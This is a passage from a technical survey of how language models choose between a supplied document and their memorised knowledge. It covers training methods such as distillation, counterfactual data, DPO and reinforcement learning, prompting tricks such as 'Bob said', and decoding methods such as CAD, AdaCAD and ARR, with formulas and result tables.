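The test compared the probabilities of only two answers, so a score of 0.22 doesn't mean that Qwen would write the remembered answer in the other 78% of cases. The researchers also measured the probability of a third answer, which came from neither the passage nor the model's memory, and it changed almost exactly as the remembered answer's did. The shuffling seems to have blocked the passage's influence without strengthening the influence of memory.

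Another experiment used sequences of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. A model can predict the second half only by copying from the first, since it can't have learned a random sequence in training. Exchanging dark parts between sequences reduced Qwen's copying accuracy almost to zero in many layers, while the matched control left it largely intact. The dark space therefore seems to help with copying in general, not only with contradictory facts.

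Strengthening the dark part made both models follow the passage more often, and weakening it made them follow it less often. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that the model uses dark directions to pass information to later attention heads, but they haven't traced how. If they are right, the logit lens misses part of the process that determines whether the model answers "London" or "Warsaw".

The researchers also built a score to detect answers that a document doesn't support. It combines the share of a model's activity in the dark space with a measure of how much the feed-forward blocks change the model's predictions. The score ranked a random unsupported answer as more suspicious than a random supported one 58% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and task, where guessing would give 50%. That often matched or beat existing detectors, but the score is too unreliable to show whether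 a particular answer came from the document.

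## Training experiments: what weakens and what strengthens reliance on the input

Training creates the attention heads and internal directions that push an answer towards the input or towards memory. So researchers look for causes by training copies of one model on different examples, or with different rewards, and testing each copy on documents that contradict what it has learned.

### When reading and remembering earn the same loss

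Most training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose a training example includes a passage saying that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, followed by a question asking for the capital. The model can find the answer in the passage or remember it. The loss is the same either way, so it doesn't favor reading the passage over remembering.

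Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, prove a general version of this. If each training question comes with only one document, then for any model that reads the documents there could be another that ignores them and has exactly the same loss. They illustrate the problem with a toy model that chooses between two answers. Let u be how far prior knowledge raises the original answer's logit above the alternative's, and v how far the document moves that difference towards the answer it supports. With the original document, the loss is

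loss = log(1 + exp(−(u + v)))

The training loss depends only on the sum of u and v. A model with u = 1 and v = 3 has the same loss, 0.018, as a model with u = 3 and v = 1, and both give the original answer 98% of the time. If someone edits the document to support the alternative, the answer depends on u − v instead. The first model, which relies mostly on the document, then gives the original answer 12% of the time, while the second, which relies mostly on memory, gives it 88% of the time.

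The proof doesn't say which of these models training will produce. That depends on the data and on which strategy is easier to learn.

### Repetition, errors and rare facts

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university and a subject of study. They tested whether a model could recall these facts, whether it could use a paragraph about somebody new, and whether it followed the paragraph or its memory when the two conflicted.

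When each training document stated a person's facts only once, the models learned to recall them but not to use a paragraph about a new person. When each document stated the facts twice in different words, the models learned to do both, and they learned to use the paragraph first. But when a paragraph contradicted a fact from training, these models followed the paragraph even if they remembered the fact with high confidence.

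The researchers next replaced 1% of the values in the earlier of the two paragraphs with errors, so copying from it predicted the later paragraph correctly only about 99% of the time. Once the model's recall was more reliable than that, it began to follow its memory when memory and the input conflicted. The shift also made the model worse at using the input when it had no relevant memory. By the end of training, it correctly answered only 31.5% of questions about new people from the supplied paragraph.

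Making some people much more common than others in the training data raised this figure to 84.0%. The model saw the rare people too seldom to remember them well, so reading the context remained useful throughout training. When the context contradicted its memory, the model came to rely on memory for the most common people and on the context for the rarest, similar to the effect of fame in larger models. Even with this uneven mixture, raising the error rate to 10% reduced the share of questions about new people that the model answered correctly to 57.4%.

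Copies of Pythia saved at different stages of pretraining show a similar sequence. The models learn to read before they learn to recall, and they prefer the context early on but later come to prefer memory, most strongly in the largest models. This is only a correlation, since nobody varied Pythia's training text. Kim and colleagues also warn that removing duplicates from training data could weaken the use of context. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because it repeated facts within a document, whereas developers mostly remove copies of whole documents or long passages.

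### Context-parametric inversion

Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that this training first increases a model's reliance on its input and then reduces it, even though many of the training examples include a document or table. On tests where the input contradicted what Llama2-7B had learned in training, the share of its answers that followed the input rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving.

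They call this rise and fall context-parametric inversion. It appeared in three model families and with three sets of instruction data, and the peak often came well before the model had seen all the examples once. It also affected instructions that involve no false facts. In one test, the model had to end the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder". Accuracy on such tasks rose from 40% to 70% before declining.

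Goyal and colleagues then removed different groups of examples from the Alpaca instruction data to find the cause. About 5% of the examples named countries or capitals, but removing them didn't prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so the decline wasn't simply due to the model memorising more of the tested facts. Keeping only the examples that came with a context didn't prevent it either. Even when the model was trained on SQuAD, a set of reading questions whose passages contain every answer word for word, its reliance on the context rose and then fell.

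Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context largely stopped the decline. One such example pairs a question about which country Lionel Messi plays for with an overview of his career, which the model doesn't need because it learned the answer in training. Ranking players from a table of scores, by contrast, requires the table.

This order follows from the loss. If p is the probability the model gives the correct answer, the pressure to raise that answer's logit is proportional to 1 − p, so examples with a low p have the most influence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that p starts at 0.1 for examples that need the context and 0.8 for examples that memory can answer. Then 1 − p is 0.9 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, and the model learns mainly to use the context. Later, p may be 0.95 for the first group and 0.85 for the second.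 Then 1 − p is 0.05 and 0.15, so the second group has more influence, and the model can improve on it by relying more on what it remembers.

Goyal and colleagues prove that this happens in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. In a real Llama model, attention to the context also rose and then fell, but they don't claim this caused the change in its answers.

Kim and colleagues seem to report the opposite. After instruction tuning, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 5% to 78% for Pythia-6.9B and from 39% to 72% for Olmo-7B. But they compared the models only before and after tuning, and a model that rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to 35% would also show an increase. The size of the final change also depends on the data and the model, which fits the inconsistent effects of post-training across model families.

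Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that few examples in three common instruction datasets depend on the context. They used an automatic score to identify the examples that do, and added an indicator to them during training. They report that this reduced the loss of context use in three models without harming general instruction-following.

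### Evidence bypass

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. Xu and colleagues used this method to train Qwen3-4B with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher.

They tested the student on QASPER, which contains questions about 1,585 research papers on language processing. For each test question, they edited the fact that determined the answer, for example by changing "improves" to "degrades", and updated every other mention that depended on it. The question and the rest of the paper stayed the same. The study's main measure is

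bypass rate = share of the questions answered correctly from the original document on which the model gives the same answer after the edit

The table compares the untrained student with versions trained in four ways. The last column shows how often each model correctly declined to answer after the researchers deleted the necessary evidence.

| Training | Accuracy on original documents | Accuracy on edited documents | Bypass rate | Correctly declined |
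|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
| Correct answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| Teacher's written reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% |
| Distillation on paired documents | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 19.1% |

A benchmark with only the original documents would show the model's 3.4-point improvement from standard distillation, but not its 5.3-point fall on edited documents or the rise in bypass.

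The bypass rate covers only the questions a model originally got right, so it covers a different set for each model. This doesn't explain the increase, though. Multiplying accuracy by bypass rate gives the share of all questions on which the student was originally right and kept its answer after the edit. That share rose from about 10% before distillation to about 19% afterwards.

Distillation also hadn't made the student worse at handling edits in general. When the researchers reworded the evidence without changing its meaning, distillation raised accuracy by 3.2 points, almost as much as on the original documents. On PeerQA, a second set of questions about research papers, it raised accuracy by 2.1 points with the original documents and lowered it by 2.6 with the edited ones.

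The effect was larger where the student already favoured the original answer. Before distillation, Xu and colleagues measured this preference without a document and divided the questions into quarters by its strength. Distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the quarter with the weakest preference and from 29% to 49% in the quarter with the strongest. This fits the idea that training strengthened the existing prior, although the quarters may also have differed in other ways, such as the type of question.

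Distillation doesn't always have this effect. When the researchers showed the teacher, but not the student, the exact passage that determined each answer, the student reached 60.6% on original documents and 52.6% on edited ones, with a bypass rate of only 14.8%. The teacher may therefore have passed on its own difficulty in finding the evidence. This remedy requires someone to mark the right passage for every training question.

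### Training on paired documents

Evidence-paired on-policy distillation (EP-OPD) gives the student two documents for each training question. Document D₀ supports answer a₀, and document D₁ supports a different answer, a₁. A model that always gives the same answer to a question can be right for at most one of the two documents, so a model that ignores the document can no longer reach the same loss as one that reads it.

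Let s(a, D) be the average log probability per token that the student gives to answer a after document D. The method adds this term to the usual distillation loss:

pair loss = max(0, m − s(a₀, D₀) + s(a₁, D₀)) + max(0, m − s(a₁, D₁) + s(a₀, D₁))

The pair loss is zero only if each document's own answer scores higher than the other answer by at least m. Xu and colleagues set m to 0.2, so the supported answer must be at least about 22% more probable per token for the loss to be zero.

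On QASPER, EP-OPD recovered 66% of the accuracy that standard distillation had lost on edited documents and kept 85% of the gain on original ones. Across both datasets and two student sizes, it recovered 54% to 66% of the loss and kept 80% to 85% of the gain. The 4-billion-weight student still did worse on edited documents and bypassed the evidence more often than before distillation. In the quarter of examples with the strongest prior, EP-OPD lowered the bypass rate from 49% to 35%, compared with 29% before distillation.

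Adding the edited documents without the pair loss lowered the bypass rate to 27.2% but did not improve accuracy on those documents, which was 38.5%, compared with 39.2% for standard distillation. The student gave its old answers less often but did not give the new ones more often, so a low bypass rate or memorisation ratio alone doesn't show that a model uses its input accurately. The pairs in PFaithBench use the same principle to teach a model to recognise when evidence is missing.

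### Counterfactual training examples

An earlier paper, *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), used edited documents to train Google's T5 to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. In one example, an altered passage lists Brazil instead of Ukraine as the country that borders Belarus and Romania, so the correct answers are "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory.

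The training data contained 85,540 questions with their original passages and 30,653 with edited ones. Each original question also appeared with an empty passage and with a random one, and in both cases the correct passage answer was "unanswerable". The models were trained in the ordinary way, to predict the correct output. The table shows results for models with 11 billion weights that gave only the passage answer.

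| Training examples | Accuracy on original passages | Accuracy on edited passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 79.3% | 66.8% |
| Original and edited | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| Original, empty and random | 80.8% | 69.3% |
| All four kinds | 78.3% | 85.0% |

The two kinds of added training data helped each other. Adding edited passages to training raised the share of random passages that the model recognised as unable to answer the question from 28% to 99%.

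Giving two answers didn't improve accuracy, but it can show a user that the passage and the model's memory disagree. This works only if the two answers are independent. A two-answer model trained only on original and edited passages gave the same answer twice for 92% of edited passages, so the answer meant to come from memory mostly repeated the passage. Training on all four kinds of passage lowered that share to 18%.

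Training on counterfactual examples doesn't transfer well to other kinds of conflict. Goyal and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the Alpaca data, increasing its size by 10%. The model became better at following false biographies but no better at ending famous sayings with the wrong word. Its accuracy on SQuAD also fell from 76% to 62%. They suggest this happened because counterfactual examples discourage answers that agree with real facts, and SQuAD's passages support such answers. DisentQA's accuracy on original passages fell much less, perhaps because its training data also included many unaltered examples of the same task.

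### Preference training

Counterfactual examples show a model the right answer, and preference training also shows it an answer to avoid. For *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote pairs of preferred and rejected responses using facts from Wikidata. In one example, the supplied text falsely says that the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American citizen and that Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. The question asks who leads Moore's country of citizenship. The preferred response reasons from the text and answers Komšić, while the rejected one reasons from real facts and answers Charles III.

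The method uses direct preference optimization (DPO). Let x be the text and question, g the preferred response and b the rejected one. If p is the model's probability for a response during training and p₀ its probability before training, then

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(g | x) / p₀(g | x) ) − log( p(b | x) / p₀(b | x) ) ] )

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model near its starting point. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the expression in square brackets is log 4. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. A model that becomes equally more likely to give both responses gains nothing.

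Bi and colleagues tested the models on ConFiQA, their own set of questions with altered passages. The table shows the results for questions that need only one fact. For comparison, it includes models they trained to imitate the preferred responses without seeing the rejected ones.

| Model | Context answers before | After imitation | After Context-DPO | Memorisation ratio before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
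| Llama2-7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% | 29.4% → 3.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% | 55.3% → 15.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% | 50.8% → 12.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% | 65.4% → 13.5% |

These are gains of 31 to 50 percentage points. The abstract's "35% to 280%" is relative to the starting rates. Gains were smaller on some harder questions. When an answer required several steps and every step contained a false statement, Llama2-7B improved only from 38.8% to 52.7%.

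The failure of imitation is surprising because later researchers got a large gain from it. The failure may be due to how Bi and colleagues trained that comparison model, so the table doesn't prove that a model needs to see rejected answers.

### Reinforcement learning with rules

A preference pair requires somebody to write both responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own, and a program can reward them automatically if the answer is easy to check. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, used this approach for a method named CANOE. They had GPT-4o write documents and questions from Wikidata facts and kept 10,000 examples:

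- 2,000 with a document that states the answer
- 2,000 that require the model to combine several facts
- 1,000 with several documents in random order, some of them irrelevant
- 5,000 with false facts in the document

For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a full answer in complete sentences, then a short answer of a few words. Three rules each award 0 or 1:

reward = short answer is correct + full answer is sufficient + format is correct

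To check the full answer, the program replaces the document with the full answer and asks the model the question again. The full answer earns its point if the model still gives the correct short answer. With a true fact, the model might pass this check from memory even if its full answer is useless. The false documents mostly prevent this, because an answer from memory would then be wrong.

The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage:

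advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If four responses earn 3, 3, 1 and 1 points, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. Training then makes the 3-point responses more likely and the 1-point responses less likely.

The reward for full answers was essential. When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, the model learned to copy pieces of the document even when the task was to write a summary, and a quality score for its longer writing fell from 64.3 to 23.5 out of 100. With all three rewards, the score rose to 79.7.

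Across 11 tasks, CANOE raised Llama-3-8B's average score from 57.4% to 73.6% when an answer counted as correct if it contained the right words. The paper emphasises a larger gain, from 47.7% to 70.3%, under scoring that requires an exact match on most short-answer tasks. Part of that larger gain comes from the format of the answers. On one set of true documents, the exact-match score rose by 71 points, but the share of responses that contained the right answer rose by only 26 points.

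The improvement was also smaller on documents from real searches, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%, than on ConFiQA, where it rose from 58.2% to 80.9%. About three quarters of the gain on short answers remained when the researchers replaced the false training documents with true ones, so training on false documents wasn't responsible for most of it.

Si and colleagues also tested Context-DPO on the same Llama model. It raised accuracy on ConFiQA to 72.9% but lowered accuracy on FaithEval's counterfactual multiple-choice questions from 52.0% to 37.5%. CANOE raised accuracy on the same FaithEval questions to 74.6%. Imitation training on CANOE's 10,000 examples raised ConFiQA accuracy to 70.3% but lowered accuracy on real search results from 44.8% to 21.0%. Training that improves accuracy on invented passages can therefore make a model worse at using ordinary documents.

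### What happens to memory and other abilities

Training a model to follow documents could make it worse at answering without them. Si and colleagues asked FaithEval's questions with no document and found that CANOE had not reduced accuracy. Bi and colleagues reported no harm on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Both checks cover widely known subjects, so they could miss a loss of knowledge about rarer facts.

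Other training experiments did find a drawback. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports that models trained with supplied knowledge use that knowledge better but store and use less parametric knowledge. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes a related effect, "context addiction", in models trained from scratch on artificial tasks. On tasks that manipulated bits or strings, models trained with more worked examples per prompt depended more on them, and their accuracy fell almost to chance when the examples contradicted the rule. This did not happen on an arithmetic task. Models probably rely on examples when copying a pattern from them is easier than learning the rule.

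Too much reliance on the input can also lead a model to copy text that has little to do with the task. *Contrast Matters* (2026) trained translation models with example translations similar to the sentence to be translated. When the examples were no longer similar, the model sometimes repeated one of them instead of translating. In one case, the copied example shared only the word "Iraq" with the sentence. Training with a mixture of similar and dissimilar examples reduced this problem.

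In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on supplied text made it more faithful to that text but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop, since scores also fell considerably among answers of similar length.

### When the document is false

The main risk of these methods is that the model will repeat false statements from its input, and the tests that show the methods work also show this risk. ConFiQA counts each repetition of a false statement as a success, and Context-DPO raised Llama2-7B's repetition rate from 61.5% to 92.3%.

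Whether such training helps depends on how often the documents are right. Suppose it raises the share of conflicts in which a model follows the document from 60% to 90%, and the model otherwise answers from memory. If the document is right in 90% of conflicts and memory in the other 10%, accuracy rises from 58% to 82%. If the document is right in only 20% and memory in the other 80%, accuracy falls from 44% to 26%. *Task Matters* found a similar trade-off without training, when the prompt repeated the passage to strengthen its influence.

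Xu and colleagues warn that their method, EP-OPD, also can't guarantee true answers when the evidence is false. They add that following edited documents shouldn't count as a general measure of trustworthiness.

Kim and colleagues tested a way to adjust how much a model relies on documents. They started with a small model that nearly always followed the context because it had learned from error-free biographies. They then trained it briefly on biographies with errors in 1%, 5% or 10% of the values. After this, the model answered from memory more often, especially for facts it remembered confidently, and higher error rates strengthened the effect. Training on clean biographies had the opposite effect on a model that had learned from text with errors.

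They suggest using more errors in training for models that will search the open web and fewer for those that will read curated legal or medical databases. So far they have shown this only with invented biographies. The method teaches a model how reliable documents are on average, so the model would still need other evidence to tell a false web page from a true one.

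## Changing the prompt or the decoding

Most people can't retrain the model they use, but they can reword the prompt. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can also change the decoding, the step that chooses each token from the model's scores. Neither change alters the weights, so a user can apply either one to a single request.

### Asking what Bob thinks

An early prompting method presents the document as somebody's statement. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts "Bob said" before the passage, encloses the passage in quotation marks, and adds "in Bob's opinion" to the question. A model can often answer a factual question from memory, but it has to use the passage to answer a question about Bob's opinion.

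They tested this on text-davinci-003, a now obsolete OpenAI model, using passages with swapped names. In one, someone called Bosco performs at the 2017 Super Bowl instead of Lady Gaga. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a passage. Some prompts included up to 16 worked examples, with either true or altered passages. The table shows the memorisation ratio.

| Prompt | No examples | Examples with true passages | Examples with altered passages |
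|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob's opinion and an instruction to use the text | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

The choice of examples mattered more than attributing the passage to Bob. Examples with true passages made the model rely more on memory, probably because it could answer them without reading the passages. Goyal and colleagues found a similar effect in training. Examples with altered passages lowered the memorization ratio to 7.0%, even with the plain question. A user who has no examples can still get much of the benefit by adding "based on the given text" to the question, which lowered the ratio from 35.2% to 16.6%.

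The prompts did little harm when the passage was true. Without examples, the share of responses containing the right answer fell from 92.1% to 90.5%.

They also made the model better at declining to answer when a document lacked the answer. When the search results didn't answer a question about recent news, text-davinci-003 correctly chose "I don't know" 30.6% of the time with the plain prompt and 87.8% with the combined one, and it still answered every answerable question correctly. With the combined prompt and three examples, Llama-2-7B-chat declined 91.8% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 43.5%, from 88.7% with the plain prompt and no examples.

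Zhou and colleagues assume that the document is reliable, so they treat a lower memorisation ratio as always better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 already follow nearly every false sentence given on its own, so attributing the sentence to Bob can't increase that much, though it might help with longer documents.

### Seven techniques on the same questions

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on the same three datasets, whereas researchers usually test a new technique on the problem they designed it for. The comparison used 11 models up to GPT-4.1, although not every technique could run on every model. Six of the techniques were prompting, fine-tuning, two ways of removing attention heads and two kinds of contrastive decoding. The seventh had the model check in separate steps whether the document was relevant and whether its answer was faithful, then correct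 itself.

Each document supported the right answer, contradicted the model's memory or was irrelevant to the question. With a relevant document, the model scored a point for giving the document's answer. With an irrelevant one, it scored a point for repeating the answer it had given without any document, even if that answer was wrong. The scores measure which source the model used, not whether its answer was right.

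Prompting, fine-tuning and removing memory heads all brought the models close to a perfect score on one-sentence contradictions like the one about Poland. The same techniques helped much less with Wikipedia passages or with web evidence for fact-checking.

Techniques that made models follow relevant documents more often also tended to make irrelevant ones more distracting, and vice versa. On the two more realistic datasets, the average gain across all kinds of document was close to zero. On the Wikipedia questions, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B followed relevant documents 74.2% of the time but kept its own answer after irrelevant ones only 46.3% of the time. A smaller Qwen model with the separate checks followed relevant documents less often (59.1%) but kept its own answer after irrelevant ones more often (73.3%).

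The separate checks seem to have avoided this trade-off on the fact-checking questions, where the 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 74.3% and 94.1%. But only 0.4% of those documents, about 17, were irrelevant, so the 94.1% comes from the model keeping its answer on 16 of them.

Prompting never did much harm, and it takes almost no extra compute. But Hagström and colleagues chose the best of 12 prompts for each model and dataset, so a user who writes a single prompt should expect somewhat worse results.

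### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD) increases the document's influence by adjusting the model's token probabilities, rather than by using a prompt to tell the model to pay more attention to the document. The method, described in *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), runs the model twice for every token, once with the document and once without, and favours tokens that the document makes more likely.

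Let c be the document, x the question together with the answer so far, and y a possible next token. The new probability is proportional to

p(y | c, x) × [ p(y | c, x) / p(y | x) ]^α

The fraction in brackets is the ratio whose logarithm is pointwise mutual information, and α sets how much it counts. With α = 0, the method does nothing. The logarithm of a token's probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax ignores such constants. Taking logarithms therefore gives

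score(y) = (1 + α) × (logit with the document) − α × (logit without it)

Suppose a document places the Polish capital in London. With the document, the model gives London a probability of 0.4 and Warsaw 0.6. Without it, London has 0.01 and Warsaw 0.99. With α = 1, the two cities get

London: 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.01) = 16

Warsaw: 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.99) ≈ 0.36

London's new probability is 16 / 16.36, or about 98%. With α = 0.5 it would be 84%. The method increases London's probability this much because the document had already raised it fortyfold, even though Warsaw was still more likely before this adjustment.

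Here the method has turned a probably correct answer into an almost certainly wrong one. Now suppose the document reports Spain's win over Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final, and a model trained before the match gives Spain and Argentina the probabilities that London and Warsaw had. The method raises Spain to 98%, which is what the user needs. The calculation is the same in both cases because the formula doesn't account for whether the document is true.

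The method can also strengthen an instruction. Shi and colleagues asked models to end famous sayings with the wrong word, such as "Better late than early". Applying the method, which compares the scores with and without the instruction, raised the share of sayings that LLaMA-30B ended as instructed from 25.8% to 50.6%. In the invented pesto example from the first section, the same calculation with α = 1 would lower "pine" from 9% to 0.2%. It would also have the unintended effect of lowering "Parmesan" from 67% to 27%, because the instruction had raised "sunflower" and the method exaggerates that rise.

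Context-aware decoding (CAD) helps less when a model already answers from the passage. On passages with swapped names, it raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, which had only been pretrained, from 9.6% to 37.7%. The larger FLAN-T5 model, which had also been trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%.

Running the model a second time adds computation for every token, though the second run's input is shorter because it leaves out the document. CAD also needs the logits, which companies often don't provide for their closed models.

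### What goes wrong when the document agrees

CAD should make no difference when the document contains nothing new to the model. If the probabilities are the same with and without the document, the fraction in the formula is 1 for every token. But in practice a document always changes the probabilities a little, and CAD can exaggerate tiny changes.

In an invented example, the right token has a probability of 0.9 with or without the document, while an irrelevant word from the document has a probability of 0.02 with it and 0.0001 without it. With α = 1, the right token scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the irrelevant word scores 0.02 × 200 = 4, so the irrelevant word ranks first even though the model would almost never have chosen it otherwise.

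Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) report in *AdaCAD* that a model using CAD, when asked how many steps the CN Tower has, named a man who had climbed them in under eight minutes. They also measured the damage CAD does on two sets of passages, one with swapped names that contradicted what Llama3-70B had learned in training, and one they had edited to agree with whatever answer the model gave without the passages.

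| Decoding | Accuracy when the passage contradicts memory | Accuracy when it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD, α = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD is their remedy. It sets α separately for each token, according to how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It measures this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the probabilities with and without the document, and m is their average, then

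α = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the persuasion score. The result is 0 when p and q are the same. The program uses natural logarithms, so α can't exceed 0.69.

AdaCAD achieved less than half of CAD's gain on passages that contradicted what the model had learned, but it avoided almost all of CAD's losses on passages that agreed. Averaged over six question sets and four models, AdaCAD was 2.4 points more accurate than ordinary decoding, while CAD with α = 1 was 11.8 points less accurate. Part of CAD's poor result came from using the same α everywhere. Tuning α for each dataset on Llama3-8B brought CAD within 3.4 points of AdaCAD.

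### Pulling back towards memory

AdaCAD can push an answer towards the document weakly or strongly, but it can never push towards memory. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, make this clear by writing several decoding methods in one form:

new p(y) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 − τ) × p(y | c, x)^τ

With τ = 0, the model answers from memory, and with τ = 1, it uses the document as usual. Values between 0 and 1 mix the two. Above 1, the first exponent is negative, so the method penalises outputs that are likely from memory alone. CAD is the case where τ = 1 + α.

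Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR) can set τ above or below 1. It compares the model's highest token probability with and without the document. If that probability is higher with the document, ARR sets τ above 1, and otherwise below 1. The distance from 1 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

In the example about Poland, the model's highest probability is 0.6 with the document and 0.99 without it, so ARR moves towards memory. The table shows each method applied to the same four probabilities.

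| Method | τ | Probability of "London" |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0 | 1% |
| ARR | 0.79 | 22% |
| Ordinary decoding | 1 | 40% |
| AdaCAD | 1.14 | 55% |
| CAD, α = 1 | 2 | 98% |

ARR has the best result of the methods here that use the document, but it would also lower Spain to 22% in the football example. It relies on the model being more confident when it is right, but a model can also be very confident in an outdated answer, such as last year's champion.

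To test ARR, Jiang and colleagues asked each model three versions of a question about each fact, without giving it a document. They kept a fact if the model got all three right or all three wrong, then paired it with a true or a false document. The table shows the share of Llama3-8B's answers that were exactly correct.

| Decoding | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
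|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| CAD | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| AdaCAD | 51.5% | 3.3% | 48.5% |
| ARR | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |

Ordinary decoding also almost always failed when the document was wrong, so CAD and AdaCAD could lower accuracy only slightly. ARR recovered the correct answer in a third of these cases with Llama3-8B and in 16% to 23% with the other three base models.

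CAD did surprisingly badly in the first column, where the document was right and the model needed to follow it. Much of the loss probably comes from damaged wording, because a strong contrast can change when a model stops writing as well as which answer it gives. Llama3-8B tended to answer "Sudan" and then keep copying from the document, which doesn't count as an exact match. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland".

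On ordinary search questions with reliable passages, ARR lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.4% to 48.4%. The paper's average for that model hardly changes because the average also includes the new test, on which ARR did well.

Another approach is to decide before answering whether any contrast is necessary. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, trained a small classifier to predict conflicts from the model's attention. Inputs without a predicted conflict get ordinary decoding, and the rest get a contrast of varying strength. On a set of trivia questions, Llama3-8B scored 88.0% with this method, 88.6% with ordinary decoding and 55.8% with CAD. On passages with swapped names, it scored 65.3% with this method, 47.2% with ordinary decoding and 56.0% with CAD. However, the classifier predicts only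 whether there is a conflict, and the method always favours the document when one is predicted.

### One question, four contexts

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a benchmark named GRACE to test methods on documents of uneven quality. Each question comes with facts from Wikidata in four versions. One contains the facts that lead to the answer, one lacks a necessary fact, one replaces that fact with a wrong one, and one includes both the right and the wrong fact. The question and the model's own knowledge stay the same across the versions, so any change in the answer comes from the context.

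The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on 675 questions. "Plain reading" means a single prompt that lets the model use both the context and its own knowledge.

| Method | Right | Missing | Wrong | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reading | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 |
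| CAD, α = 1 | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 |

AdaCAD had the best score on right contexts of all 13 existing methods tested, and one of the worst on wrong ones.

Suppose a share π of the contexts are right and the rest are wrong. If the questions are otherwise the same, a method that doesn't take π into account has an average score of

S(π) = π × (score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong contexts)

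This is a straight line in π, the share of contexts that are right. AdaCAD's line rises from −61.5 when every context is wrong to 66.8 when every context is right, and plain reading's rises from −19.1 to 55.7. AdaCAD scores higher than plain reading only when π is above 0.79. Declining every question always scores zero, which is better than plain reading when π is below about 0.26.

Of these three options, the best is therefore to decline when fewer than 26% of contexts are right, to read plainly between 26% and 79%, and to use AdaCAD above 79%. The best available score at each π is the highest of the three lines, so it bends upwards as π grows, and no single line matches it everywhere. Improving AdaCAD would move its line, but to choose among the options the user would still need some idea of how often the contexts are right.

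### Why disagreement doesn't show who is right

AdaCAD adapts to each question using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, which stays the same if p and q are swapped. Suppose a model gives Warsaw 90% without a document and London 90% with a false document. In another case, it gives Argentina 90% without a document and Spain 90% with a true document. If the rest of the probability goes to the other answer in each case, the divergence is 0.37 both times, so AdaCAD pushes equally hard towards the false document and the true one.

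The measurements from GRACE support this. When the context was wrong, AdaCAD's average weight on the first token was almost the same whether the model would have answered correctly without the context (0.345) or wrongly (0.343). The average weight was somewhat higher for wrong contexts (0.335) than for right ones (0.284), so if anything AdaCAD pushed harder towards the document when the document was wrong.

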